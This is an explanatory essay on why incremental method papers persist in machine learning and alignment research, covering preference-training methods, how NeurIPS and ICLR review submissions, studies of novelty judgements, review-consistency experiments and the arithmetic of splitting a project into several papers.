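# Publication incentives and the incremental method paper in alignment research

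## What is an incremental method paper, and why do researchers write them?

An incremental method paper is a paper whose main contribution is a modest change to an existing method. Its authors usually give the changed method a name and report that it beats earlier methods on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Such papers are common across machine learning, including in alignment research, the branch that aims to make AI systems behave as people intend.

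Researchers disagree about the value of incremental method papers. Critics say they take up capable people's time and produce methods that nobody uses. Defenders say engineering has always advanced by small steps that others can compare and build on. Deciding who is right requires some knowledge of the methods and of the conferences that publish the papers.

### Alignment methods and post-training

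An alignment method is a procedure for making a model behave as intended, or for checking whether it does. With language models, most of these procedures come after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. A pretrained model can continue almost any document, but it may well follow a question with more questions, because many web pages contain lists of questions. Post-training makes it follow instructions and behave as its developers want.

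The simplest form of post-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to a range of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. But good answers are expensive to write, and imitation gives the model no examples of what to avoid. Developers therefore also collect preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt and a label that marks the better one.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those pairs in two stages. Developers first train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers, to give higher scores to the answers people preferred than to the ones they rejected. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the language model more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, this training can lead to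 odd answers that score highly but read badly. To reduce this risk, developers usually add a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and it has many successors.

Even this short description contains many choices, such as how strong to make the penalty, or what to do with pairs on which the labellers disagreed. A researcher can change any one of them and leave the rest alone. Researchers can also adjust other alignment methods one part at a time, including sparse autoencoders (small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a few features a person may be able to interpret) and unlearning (training intended to remove particular knowledge from a model).

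### The standard form of the paper

Suppose a doctoral student notices that a popular preference-training method makes models' answers longer but not better. The student documents this flaw in the paper's introduction, then changes one term in the loss function, the quantity that training minimizes, so that training no longer rewards length alone. The student also names the new version, often with an acronym that echoes the name of the original method.

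The main table comes next, with methods as rows and benchmarks as columns. The new method is in the bottom row, with its scores in bold. The other rows show the baselines, which are existing methods the student compares with the new one. The ablations follow the table. Each ablation tests the method with one part removed. If the gain disappears when the student removes the new term but remains when the student removes other parts, the new term probably caused it.

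Many papers also have a theory section. *In Defense of the Paper* (Lockwood, 2021), a workshop paper on publishing incentives, argued that reviewers expect mathematics and that authors supply it whether or not it is relevant to the method. Lockwood's example is a famous 2018 reinforcement learning paper that spends nearly a page proving that a simplified version of its algorithm converges. The simplified version keeps its values in a table, but the actual algorithm uses neural networks, so the proofs do not apply to it.

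Incremental method papers are useful because readers learn what problem the authors saw and what they changed, and can compare the result with earlier ones. Their weak point is the comparison with the baseline, because every method depends on hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that the researcher picks before training. Hyperparameter tuning means trying several settings and keeping the one that scores best. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the score of each run is drawn from the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of one point. A student who tries the new method at twenty settings and keeps the best, but runs the baseline once, will on average report an apparent gain of nearly two points without cheating.

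Lockwood described a less innocent version, jokingly known in the field as "Grad Student Descent". In it, researchers change hyperparameters more or less at random until the score rises a little, then credit the rise to a theoretical idea, because random tuning is not a publishable method. Lockwood did not say how often this happens, but cited earlier studies that traced reported gains to random seeds and to code-level details such as the learning rate. An ablation guards against this error only if researchers tune the stripped-down version as carefully as the full one.

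### How a machine learning conference works

Machine learning researchers most want to publish at large annual conferences. Three of the best known are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). NeurIPS is typical of these conferences, though some details differ.

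NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) set deadlines of 4 May for abstracts and 6 May for full papers. The main-track handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) limits the main text to nine pages and requires authors to remove their names. Authors also pick a contribution type. The organisers expect most papers to fall under "General", which is where a typical method paper would go. They warn that the bar "is expected to be high" for two of the other types, one for risky ideas with preliminary results and one for negative results.

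Reviewers, who are researchers themselves, bid on the papers they would like to review. Each paper gets several reviewers and an area chair, a more senior researcher who checks the reviews and runs the discussion. The authors respond with a rebuttal of up to 10,000 characters for each review. They may report new results but may not revise the paper. The area chair and reviewers question the authors and then confer without them. The area chair and a senior area chair then decide together whether to accept the paper. Authors learned the outcome on 24 September. They can submit a rejected paper to the next conference.

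Reviewers' scores do not fully determine which papers are accepted. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes area chairs who fought for papers that reviewers disliked and often got them accepted. It also describes highly rated papers that the program chairs rejected because an area chair had found a serious problem late in the process.

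Conferences outrank journals partly out of habit, though the evidence on the reasons is indirect. Speed probably helps, since the decision came 20 weeks after the paper deadline and authors knew both dates in advance. Conferences also bring papers more attention. In October 2026 NeurIPS announced that it would host presentations of 88 papers already accepted by three journals, so that the work could "get increased visibility". Employers and funders reinforce the ranking. Lockwood observed that they reward researchers for the number of papers they have at major conferences, because papers are easy to count and quality can't be measured objectively.

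The numbers have grown very quickly. The figures up to 2024 in the table below come from Paper Copilot's *nips statistics*, an online tally of conference results, and those for 2025 come from the programme chairs.

| NeurIPS main track | Submissions | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,678 | 411 | 24.5% |
| 2017 | 3,240 | 691 | 21.3% |
| 2020 | 9,467 | 1,899 | 20.1% |
| 2024 | 15,671 | 4,035 | 25.7% |
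| 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |

Submissions and acceptances both rose almost thirteenfold in eleven years, so an author's chance of acceptance hardly changed. ICML is now of similar size. 陈 (2026), in *ICML 精选 Spotlight Poster 汇总*, reported that it accepted 6,352 papers in 2026. The organisers singled out 536 of these as "spotlights", or 2.2% of submissions, which implies about 24,000 submissions.

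NeurIPS had 20,518 reviewers in 2025, along with 1,663 area chairs and 199 senior area chairs, or roughly 13 papers for each area chair and 108 for each senior one. The programme chairs acknowledged that with growth on this scale, more papers go to less experienced people. Zhong (2026), in *Position*, a paper on reforming the review system, argued that overload pushes senior area chairs towards numerical scores and other shortcuts, and complained of reviewers who write "no theory" or "needs more experiments" on every submission. An author who expects such a reviewer has good reason to include a page of proofs and one more ablation, even if the idea doesn't need them.

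### Who faces the incentive

Doctoral students and early-career researchers feel the pressure to publish most. Lockwood counted about five major conferences a year at which the field expects them to publish, and described the result as a drift towards the "minimum publishable unit", the smallest piece of work that will get through review. Lockwood argued that a rational student would choose two weaker papers at two conferences over one strong paper at one. The argument is based on how institutions reward people, not on a survey of what students do, but it is hard to fault as a description of the incentives.

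Established academics face a gentler form of the same pressure, since they need grants and their students need to graduate. In counts from ICLR 2025 that Zhong reproduced, the most prolific first author, usually the person who did most of the work, had 7 submissions, and the hundredth most prolific had 3. The most prolific last author, normally the supervisor, had 34. Zhong concluded that the high number of submissions comes from the whole community rather than a few hyperactive lead authors, because nobody faces an immediate penalty for submitting a paper that isn't ready or resubmitting a rejected one.

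The pressure to publish very likely reaches people outside universities too. An applicant for a job at an AI laboratory needs something that a stranger can assess quickly, and a first-author paper at a known conference serves well. Fellows in safety training programmes have the same need but less time, since they typically work with a mentor for a few months. They can finish a project in that time if it changes one component and uses an existing benchmark, but may not if they first have to work out how to measure something new.

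Staff at AI companies are under less pressure to publish. Their employer can judge a method by whether it improves the company's models, and may prefer that they not publish it at all. Many still publish at conferences, though, and Lockwood noted that Google alone contributed to more than 12% of the papers at NeurIPS 2020. Independent researchers can post their work on forums without a reviewer's approval, but they still have to attract readers.

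### The claim under test

Many papers clearly make only small contributions, but we can conclude little from that. Most work in any mature science is small, and a conference that accepts more than 5,000 papers a year could hardly fill its programme with breakthroughs.

A much stronger claim is that reviewing, benchmarks and the habit of naming methods change which methods researchers build. The weak claim implies only that conferences select from work people would have done anyway, while the strong claim implies that researchers choose projects with that selection in mind. The student in the invented case chooses to work on long-windedness because a benchmark can measure it, and passes over a flaw that no benchmark measures. If the new method only ties with the baseline, the student drops it, even if it is simpler and needs less compute.

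We can't observe the methods that nobody built, so evidence for the strong claim has to be indirect. It would help to know whether reported gains survive when other people rerun the comparison with equal tuning, and whether companies adopt the methods when they train models for real use. Neither would be conclusive, because a gain can disappear due to an honest mistake, and readers may still have learned something from a method that no company adopts.

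A rival explanation is that incremental papers are cheaper to produce. A university group with a handful of processors can alter a loss function and run a standard benchmark within weeks, but it cannot train a large model from scratch. If cost explains most incremental papers, researchers would keep writing them even if reviewers' tastes changed. Some incremental work is also worth doing in itself. Lockwood, a severe critic of benchmark-chasing, granted that better hyperparameters help people who use models in practice, and doubted only that they belonged in conference proceedings. A large number of incremental papers is therefore not enough to establish the strong claim about incentives, which requires that the same researchers, with the same budgets, would have built different methods under different rewards.

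Written conference rules give the incremental method paper little direct support. NeurIPS bans "thin slicing", which means submitting several very similar papers in the hope that one gets in, and may reject both of two overlapping papers if either would make the other too incremental. In its call for papers, it also encourages in-depth analysis of existing methods, which need not produce a new method or name. If conferences do steer researchers towards small named improvements, that pressure must come mostly from how reviewers apply the rules and from what employers count afterwards.

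## What do reviewers reward when they judge novelty?

Novelty is how far a paper differs from earlier work. Conference review forms usually call it originality, and the official definitions are broad. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers that originality "does not necessarily require introducing an entirely new method". A paper that draws new insights from evaluating existing methods, or improves their efficiency or fairness, is "also equally valuable". A new combination of existing techniques can count too, if the authors explain why they combined them. NeurIPS used nearly the same wording in its *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025), and also asked reviewers who disputed a paper's novelty to cite the earlier work.

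Taken literally, this means that a careful comparison of ten existing preference-training methods could earn the same originality score as an eleventh method.

### Contribution types at NeurIPS 2026

The larger change in 2026 was the introduction of contribution types, which NeurIPS (2026) announced on its blog as a way to encourage a wider range of papers. Authors cannot change a paper's type after submission. Reviewers fill in the same form for every paper but interpret its criteria according to the paper's type.

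| Contribution type | Main contribution | What counts as original |
|---|---|---|
| General | Any other contribution (most papers) | A new insight, task, framing, metric or method, or a well-argued combination of existing techniques |
| Theory | Analysis and proofs | A new proof technique, tools from another field, or a new way to define a problem |
| Use-Inspired | An approach designed for a specific real-world need | Existing methods combined to suit the data, or a new framing of a familiar problem |
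| Concept & Feasibility | A promising idea too broad for one paper to validate | A highly novel idea that changes how people approach a problem |
| Negative Results | Understanding of a negative result | A surprising result |

Suppose a researcher tunes DPO and a published variant of it equally carefully and finds no difference between them. For a Negative Results paper, NeurIPS wants a deeper analysis behind such a finding, and the result must concern something that people would need or want. It must also be surprising, meaning that it should "run counter to a popularly held understanding". The organisers' example of a paper that would fail is a proof that a linear classifier, which separates two groups with a straight line, cannot trace a curved boundary. The proof would be rigorous, clear and important, but not original, because readers would already know or expect the result.

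The DPO result could also be dismissed as unsurprising if readers already suspect that most variants add little, but they still wouldn't know which variants to avoid. Suppose that 20 out of 100 variants of a method really improve on it. All 20 show a gain, and so do 20 of the 80 useless ones because of uneven tuning. Half of the 40 papers that report gains are then wrong. A reader who knows these odds will not be surprised when a careful re-test finds no gain, but only re-testing can show which 20 methods are worth using.

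The two papers that the organisers chose as examples of this type also set a high standard, and neither much resembles a failed attempt to reproduce a one-point gain. One, from 2016, argued that the usual explanations of why classical models work on new data cannot account for deep learning. The other, from 2017, proved that a risk score cannot satisfy several reasonable definitions of fairness at once.

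A paper that reports the one-point gain has an easier path through review. Under General, reviewers judging significance ask whether the submission addresses "a difficult task in a better way than previous work", and a higher benchmark score is an obvious way to show that it does. The altered component can serve as the new method, and the result doesn't have to be surprising.

The researcher with the DPO result could instead submit it as a General paper, since the originality wording for that type covers evaluations of existing methods. The researcher could also submit to the separate Evaluations & Datasets track, whose organisers give a paper with negative results on AI in health care as one example. The rules therefore allow such work, but the researcher who found no gain faces stricter requirements than the one who found a small gain, at least when each picks the type that most plainly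 describes the paper.

### What reviewers object to

Reviewers often comment on novelty. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for automated reviewers, the combined human reviews of a paper contained 5.1 claims about its novelty on average.

Most research on how such claims relate to ratings uses data from ICLR, because the conference publishes reviews even for papers it rejects. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, sampled 4,000 papers from 2024 and 2025. They had GPT-4o sort the strengths and weaknesses in each review into categories such as novelty, experiments and writing. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the reviewer's initial rating from the categories present and the length of the comments.

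Complaints about novelty and contribution carried the most weight, with an average coefficient of 0.47, compared with 0.32 for complaints about experiments and 0.23 for complaints about methodology. Praise for novelty had a coefficient of 0.18, so a lack of novelty seems to hurt a paper more than novelty helps it. But this category of complaint includes overlap with prior work and the lack of a clear contribution, as well as "incremental improvement".

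These figures warrant caution. The model scored 0.49 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, and 0.43 when it used only the number of words in each part of the review, so the content of reviewers' complaints added fairly little predictive power beyond their length. The study is also correlational, as Kargaran and colleagues stress. A reviewer who dislikes a paper for some vaguer reason may write "not novel" because that objection is easy to make and hard to answer.

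Some reviewers compare a paper carefully with earlier work when they judge its novelty. Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*, searched ICLR 2025 reviews for words such as "novel" and "incremental", and kept 182 papers whose reviews actually assessed novelty. Reading closely, they found reviewers who checked claims against earlier papers, pointed out missing comparisons, and separated improvements in implementation from new ideas. They also used a language model to compare the assessments that different reviewers gave the same paper. In that analysis, about a fifth of the assessments engaged with no prior work, and about two-thirds cited only one or two papers. The search favoured reviews that discussed novelty at length, so ordinary reviews may well engage with prior work even less.

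The reviewers in this sample agreed on a paper's novelty 62.8% of the time. They disagreed partly because they had different ideas of what should be new. For one submission, half the reviewers looked for novelty in the method and the others in the application, and they reached opposite verdicts. Reviewers also differed in what they knew. Those familiar with the history of protein design recognised a technique that others thought was original.

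Organisers in natural language processing have tried to discourage careless objections. ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for that field's main conferences, gives its reviewers a list of common but weak reasons for rejecting a paper. Several bear directly on the re-test of a DPO variant:

- The results are not surprising. Many findings look obvious in retrospect although nobody has tested them.
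- The results are not novel. A reviewer who thinks so must provide a reference, and reproductions deserve a fair hearing.
- The results do not beat the state of the art. A paper may contribute efficiency or interpretability instead.
- The results are negative. The community needs to know when something fails that people could expect to work.
- The method is too simple. Simpler solutions are preferable because they are easier to deploy.

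Since October 2024, authors have been able to report a reviewer who calls a paper "not novel" without giving references. The advice on surprise is nearly the opposite of NeurIPS's rule for Negative Results papers.

The list exists because reviewers keep making these objections. For *LazyReview: A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to pull 1,776 suspect passages from 684 reviews written in 2022, then had experienced reviewers classify 500 of the passages. Unjustified requests for extra experiments were the most common type, followed by "not enough novelty" and complaints about language. One reviewer acknowledged that a method brought improvements but called it "rather incremental" and the paper "not an eye-opener".

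Those 500 passages show which weak objections are more common than others, but not how many reviews contain them, because GPT-4 had picked out passages that looked careless. The labels are also uncertain. Agreement between the two annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.31 at first and reached 0.52 only after Purkayastha and colleagues rewrote the guidelines and added examples.

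The preference for new methods in particular is not recent. Birhane and colleagues studied the values expressed in 100 highly cited machine learning papers. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that they found performance expressed as a value in 87% of the papers. Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), ranks building on past work second among the values and novelty sixth. Authors mostly stressed the novelty of their method or theoretical result. Birhane thought this unsurprising, since acceptance depends partly on novelty. These are the values of authors who succeeded, so they are indirect evidence about reviewers, but they fit the idea that authors learn which sort of novelty to advertise.

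It seems puzzling that incremental method papers persist when reviewers so often criticize papers as "incremental". One explanation is that researchers who propose a new variant can always point to the component they changed and argue that it matters, while those who re-test an existing method have no such component. Pressure for novelty may then lead researchers to overstate small changes more than it deters them from making them, and it may most discourage papers that change nothing. None of these studies tests that explanation directly.

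### Novelty and acceptance

In 2022 and 2023, ICLR asked reviewers to rate a paper's technical and empirical novelty separately. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) used those ratings to build a sample for each kind of novelty, made up of the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated papers on which reviewers largely agreed. A paper's group correctly predicted whether ICLR accepted it in 93.5% of cases for technical novelty and 97% for empirical novelty.

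This might mean that novelty decides whether a paper is accepted, or that reviewers give a good paper high marks for everything. Liu and Zhai favour the second explanation, that reviewers don't judge novelty separately from overall quality. The samples also deliberately exclude middling and disputed papers, where a judgement about novelty could most easily change the decision.

Calling a paper novel does not appear to help. *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) assembled 24,888 ICLR papers from 2020 to 2026 (excluding 2024), half accepted and half rejected. One of its analyses predicted the decision from simple features of the text and was right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The word "novel" had a weight of 0.01, and words such as "outperform", "improve" and "superior" together had a weight of 0.02. The length of the paper had by far the largest weight, 0.47.

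Almost every method paper promises something new and better, so the near-zero weights probably mean only that these words do not set a paper apart. They don't measure whether a real gain helps. The weight on length is also hard to interpret, because the ICLR texts could include material added in response to reviewers. Other features match the complaints about padding more closely. In a larger set of 83,656 papers aimed at several conferences, mathematical notation had a weight of 0.19 and a mention of an ablation 0.14, although Konan and colleagues had to infer which of those papers had been rejected. At ICLR the weights were 0.06 and 0.09. This gives some support to Lockwood's claim that reviewers expect mathematics, but stronger papers may simply contain more analysis.

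Acceptance also correlates with factors unrelated to novelty. Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, analysed 28,358 submissions to ICLR from 2017 to 2025. Among papers with low or borderline scores, acceptance rates were higher when authors replied to reviewers faster and at greater length. This may be partly because it is easier to reply quickly when the paper is sound.

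### Why novelty is hard to measure

A reliable measure of novelty would show whether reviewers reward actual novelty or only the appearance of it. Novelty is hard to measure reliably because a paper is new only in comparison with earlier work, and somebody has to decide which earlier work to include and which similarities matter.

Liu and Zhai avoided asking people for the right answer. They took 100 papers from each of ten areas of AI research, gave each paper a pool of earlier work, and altered the pool in controlled ways. Any sensible novelty score should obey three rules:

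- It should fall when the pool comes to contain more of the paper's content.
- It should rise when the pool becomes less relevant to the paper.
- It should fall when the pool moves later in time, since other researchers have had longer to publish the same ideas.

None of the ten systems tested did well throughout. The strongest represented the text of papers numerically and measured the distance between a paper and its nearest neighbour in the pool. It lowered a paper's novelty score every time an exact copy was added to the pool, and for 99% of paraphrased copies. But when only a quarter of the paper's claims were added, reworded and scattered among different papers, it lowered the score in only 66% of cases. An incremental method paper is usually closer to this last case, because most of its parts already exist in several places.

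Real disputes were harder still for the system. Liu and Zhai collected 197 cases in which an ICLR reviewer had challenged a paper's novelty by naming a specific earlier work. Adding that work to the pool lowered the nearest-neighbour score in only 25% of cases. The earlier work was typically about the eighth closest paper in the pool, so the score was usually based on a closer one. A reviewer who knew the field could still see that the earlier work contained the same idea.

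RAG-Novelty shows that agreement with human reviewers can be misleading. The system gives a language model a paper and a summary of related work, then asks for a novelty rating. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with ICLR reviewers' scores for technical novelty. Liu and Zhai then replaced the summary with one for a random other paper, and the correlation was still 0.68. The correlation disappeared when they looked only at accepted papers. RAG-Novelty was apparently rating quality from the title and abstract, and reviewers' novelty scores were close enough to their quality scores to produce the correlation.

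Other researchers build the same confusion into their data. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) limits its "high-novelty" group from ICLR 2026 to accepted papers with ratings in the top tenth of their area, and its "low-novelty" group to rejected papers in the bottom tenth. These groups are useful for finding clear cases, but they cannot show whether reviewers ever reject a novel paper or accept a derivative one.

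More structured systems look promising. OpenNovelty, which writes an assessment and cites evidence for it, traced scattered claims to their planted sources for 76% to 78% of papers in two areas and raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered papers. An assessment with cited evidence is closer to what a careful reviewer writes, and it would give authors something specific to answer. It still doesn't settle how large a difference from earlier work should be enough.

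### The case for a novelty rule

The best argument for requiring novelty is that attention is scarce. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) estimates that the first round of reviews for ICLR 2027 had taken 188 working years by early November. The number of papers under review had grown eightfold since 2023. ACL Rolling Review (2026) received about 17,000 submissions in May 2026 and described a reviewing crisis, with submissions growing far faster than the supply of reviewers. Readers' attention is also scarce, since they must choose among thousands of accepted papers.

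Without a novelty rule, the easiest way to publish would be to repeat someone else's paper with a different dataset or a slightly different loss function. Several reviewers would have to spend time on each repeat, and readers would learn little from it. A novelty rule gives authors a reason to search the literature before they start, and to stop if they find their idea there. It also supports the ban on thin slicing, since authors have to explain what is new in each paper. These benefits grow as plausible papers become easier to write.

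The argument is weaker as a defence of how reviewers apply the rule now. NeurIPS accepts a roughly fixed share of submissions, so favouring novelty changes which papers readers see much more than how many. To catch duplicates, reviewers also need only check whether an earlier paper already contains the result. The 2025 NeurIPS form went further and had reviewers score originality from 1 to 4, so authors could gain by making their papers seem more different from earlier work than that check required.

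A minimum standard would still need an exception for deliberate replications, which some venues now invite. Replications can save other researchers effort. Once a paper reports a gain from a method, later authors may feel obliged to include that method among their baselines, and reviewers may ask for it if they don't. If the gain was never real, that work is wasted, and a single unsurprising re-test could have prevented the waste.

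## How does chance in reviewing affect what researchers submit?

Reviewers who disagree about a paper's novelty will often disagree about whether to accept it, so acceptance depends partly on who reviews the paper. NeurIPS has twice measured this effect by having two separate committees judge the same submissions.

### The two consistency experiments

The programme chairs of NeurIPS 2014 ran the first experiment, which they describe in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021). They randomly split the reviewers into two groups and sent about a tenth of the submissions to both. The 2021 chairs repeated the test with five times as many papers and did not tell reviewers that a second copy existed. They published the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023).

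| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected if both had drawn lots | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but mainly on which papers to reject. In 2021, only 99 papers were accepted by both committees, while 203 were accepted by just one. Because the 2014 sample was small, the true share of accepted papers that a different committee would have rejected could have been anywhere from about 40% to 60%. The 2021 result makes the estimate of one half more credible and suggests that reviewing did not become more random while submissions grew more than fivefold.

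Some of the disagreement is harmless. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked area chairs about papers on which the two committees had disagreed. In 48% of the answers, the area chair called the paper borderline, and in another 45% the area chair stood by the original decision. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite verdicts.

Nobody seems to have repeated the test since. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, October 2026) counts only these two experiments as direct measurements, and NeurIPS's 2026 *AI reviewing experiment* is about reviewers' use of language models instead.

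More recent figures come from simulations based on ICLR's public scores. Huang used scores from after rebuttal and discussion, and estimated that two committees would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no clear trend. The method somewhat underestimated the disagreement found in the 2021 experiment. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated decisions from first-round scores instead. In their model, fresh reviewers would have accepted 56% of the same papers in 2023 but only 47% in 2027. They attributed most of the 2027 drop to a coarser rating scale and fewer reviews per paper, and they too found no trend in final scores up to 2025. First-round scores seem to have become less informative, but it isn't clear that final decisions have.

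### Review scores, authors' rankings and later citations

Committees could disagree about individual papers and still favour important work on average. Cortes and Lawrence tested this by comparing the 2014 scores with citations seven years later. The correlation was 0.05 among the 414 accepted papers, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they could trace. They concluded that reviewers could recognise weak papers but not strong ones. Part of the difference may be statistical, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores and a correlation shrinks when one of the quantities hardly varies.

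Reviewers in 2014 also had to say whether each paper might have a major impact or was "incremental and unlikely to have much impact". Their answers correlated only weakly with the citations of accepted papers, at 0.16. The two committees' answers about the same paper correlated at 0.27. Reviewers could therefore recognise an incremental paper to some extent, but not well enough for an author to expect a consistent penalty for writing one.

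Authors may be better judges of their own work than reviewers. Just after the deadline for ICML 2023, 1,342 researchers ranked their own submissions from best to worst. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) tracked citations to 1,527 of these papers for 16 months. The papers that authors had ranked first averaged 20 citations, twice as many as those they had ranked last. Among researchers with several accepted papers, the top-ranked papers averaged 27.4 citations and the bottom-ranked 13.8. The same researchers' papers with the highest final review scores averaged 25.6 citations and those with the lowest averaged 17.6, a difference that was not statistically significant.

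That comparison depends heavily on one paper with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first but reviewers scored below the authors' other submissions. Spread over 280 authors, it adds about 3.5 citations to whichever average includes it. Without it, rankings and review scores would separate accepted papers about equally well. The case for rankings is stronger among rejected papers. Authors' favourites averaged 12.4 citations and their least favourites 6.4, while the papers with the highest and lowest review scores averaged 10.0 and 9.2.

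Citations are also an awkward measure for incremental method papers, because later authors may cite them only because they have to include the method as a baseline. Even so, the ICML results suggest that many researchers know which of their papers are weaker when they submit them.

### The arithmetic of splitting a project

Suppose a small paper has a 25% chance of acceptance at any one conference, close to the overall rate at NeurIPS. The chance of three rejections in a row is 0.75³, or 42%, so an author willing to submit it up to three times has a 58% chance of getting it in. The author could put the same total effort into two such papers or into one larger paper with a 35% chance per round. Over three rounds, the two small papers yield 2 × 0.58, or 1.16, expected acceptances, while the larger paper yields 1 − 0.65³, or 0.73.

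More generally, let *s* be the chance that a small paper eventually gets in, and *L* the same chance for the larger paper. On average, *n* small papers bring *n* × *s* acceptances, so splitting yields more acceptances whenever *n* × *s* is greater than *L*. Because *L* cannot exceed 1, splitting a project in two always yields more on average once *s* is above one half. With three rounds, *s* exceeds one half when a small paper's chance per round is above about 21%. At 25%, the author could expect more acceptances from two small papers even if the larger paper were certain to get in.

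The rule does not favour ever smaller papers, because *s* falls as papers shrink. Four papers with a 10% chance per round yield 1.08 acceptances on average, slightly fewer than two papers with a 25% chance.

Noise in reviewing makes it more attractive to split a larger paper into two small ones, because it narrows the gap between each small paper's chance of acceptance and the larger one's. If only the larger paper were good enough, perfectly accurate reviewers would accept it and reject both small ones. If acceptance were a pure lottery, quality would not matter, and two papers would always average more acceptances than one. In Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation of ICLR 2027, a paper right at the acceptance line was accepted 40% of the time, and a paper from the top tenth 75% of the time. Two papers at the line would therefore average 0.8 acceptances per round, compared with 0.75 for one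 paper from the top tenth.

Authors' optimism makes splitting look even better. In 2021, Beygelzimer and colleagues found that the median author gave a paper about a 70% chance of acceptance, though only about 26% were accepted. An author who gives each of two small papers a 70% chance expects 1.4 acceptances in one round, more than any single paper could bring.

### When the assumptions fail

The example assumes that rounds are independent, that both plans take equal effort and that rewards depend on the number of papers.

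Rounds are not fully independent, because a rejection is evidence that the paper is weak. In the 2021 experiment, each committee accepted 22.7% of papers on average, but only 14.9% of those the other committee had rejected. The next table shows how the example changes if each rejection cuts the chances of acceptance by the same proportion, about a third, and in the extreme case where every later committee repeats the first decision.

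| Expected acceptances | Two small papers | One larger paper |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent rounds | 1.16 | 0.73 |
| Chances fall by a third after each rejection | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Later committees repeat the first verdict | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Splitting produces more expected acceptances in every case, because two papers with a 25% chance each already average 0.50 acceptances in the first round, compared with 0.35 for the single larger paper. A stronger large paper could reverse this result if later rounds repeated the first verdict. With a 60% chance per round, it would average 0.60 acceptances, compared with 0.50 for the two smaller papers. If the three rounds were independent, splitting would still average more, at 1.16 compared with 0.94.

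The last row also applies to authors who give up after one rejection, as many may do. According to *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), 71.2% of 24,900 rejected ICLR submissions never reappeared as preprints or in an indexed venue, though the search may have missed some that had new titles. Cortes and Lawrence traced 54% of the papers rejected from NeurIPS 2014 and found that about a third of all rejected papers had come out in other venues.

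The assumption of equal effort is also doubtful, because two small papers need two introductions, two sets of experiments and two sets of rebuttals. In the example, splitting loses its advantage when the small papers together take more than 1.6 times as much work as the larger one. Some of the extra work falls on reviewers rather than authors, though. With three independent rounds, the two small papers would together need 4.6 submissions on average, compared with 2.1 for the larger paper.

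If employers rewarded influence instead of counting papers, the author should write the larger paper whenever it is worth more than 1.6 small ones. That may not be hard to achieve. Researchers' favourite accepted papers at ICML had twice the citations of their least favourite, although a favourite paper is not necessarily a larger one. Selection for a talk or spotlight is a less dependable reward. The two committees of 2021 picked 29 and 25 papers, and agreed on only three.

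A student who needs a single acceptance to graduate gains less from splitting the work into two small papers. If the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one small paper is accepted is 82%, compared with 73% for the larger paper. If the two small papers were always accepted or rejected together, the chance would be 58%, and the larger paper would be the better choice.

### Does noise favour method papers?

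Theory gives good reason to expect noisier reviewing to increase submissions. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) models submissions to an elite journal with a fixed number of places. Authors have a rough idea of how good their manuscript is, and they submit it if the reward for publication, multiplied by the chance of acceptance, outweighs the burden of submitting. Noisier reviewing gives weaker manuscripts a better chance, so more authors submit. If the extra submissions overstretch the reviewers, their judgements become noisier still and the cycle continues.

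Su and Su, two ICML organisers, likewise warned in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that noisy scores can encourage authors to submit more borderline papers. But Bergstrom and Gross take the quality of each manuscript as given, so their model doesn't cover how researchers decide whether to split a project or what to work on.

The 2021 experiment offers some evidence that authors respond to their odds. After the first reviews came out, the withdrawal rate was 45% higher for papers reviewed by one committee than for papers reviewed by two. Beygelzimer and colleagues suspected that authors were less likely to withdraw when they had a second chance of acceptance. That explanation is convincing because the papers sent to two committees were picked at random. However, these authors had already written their papers, so we can learn little from their behaviour about how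 they chose their projects.

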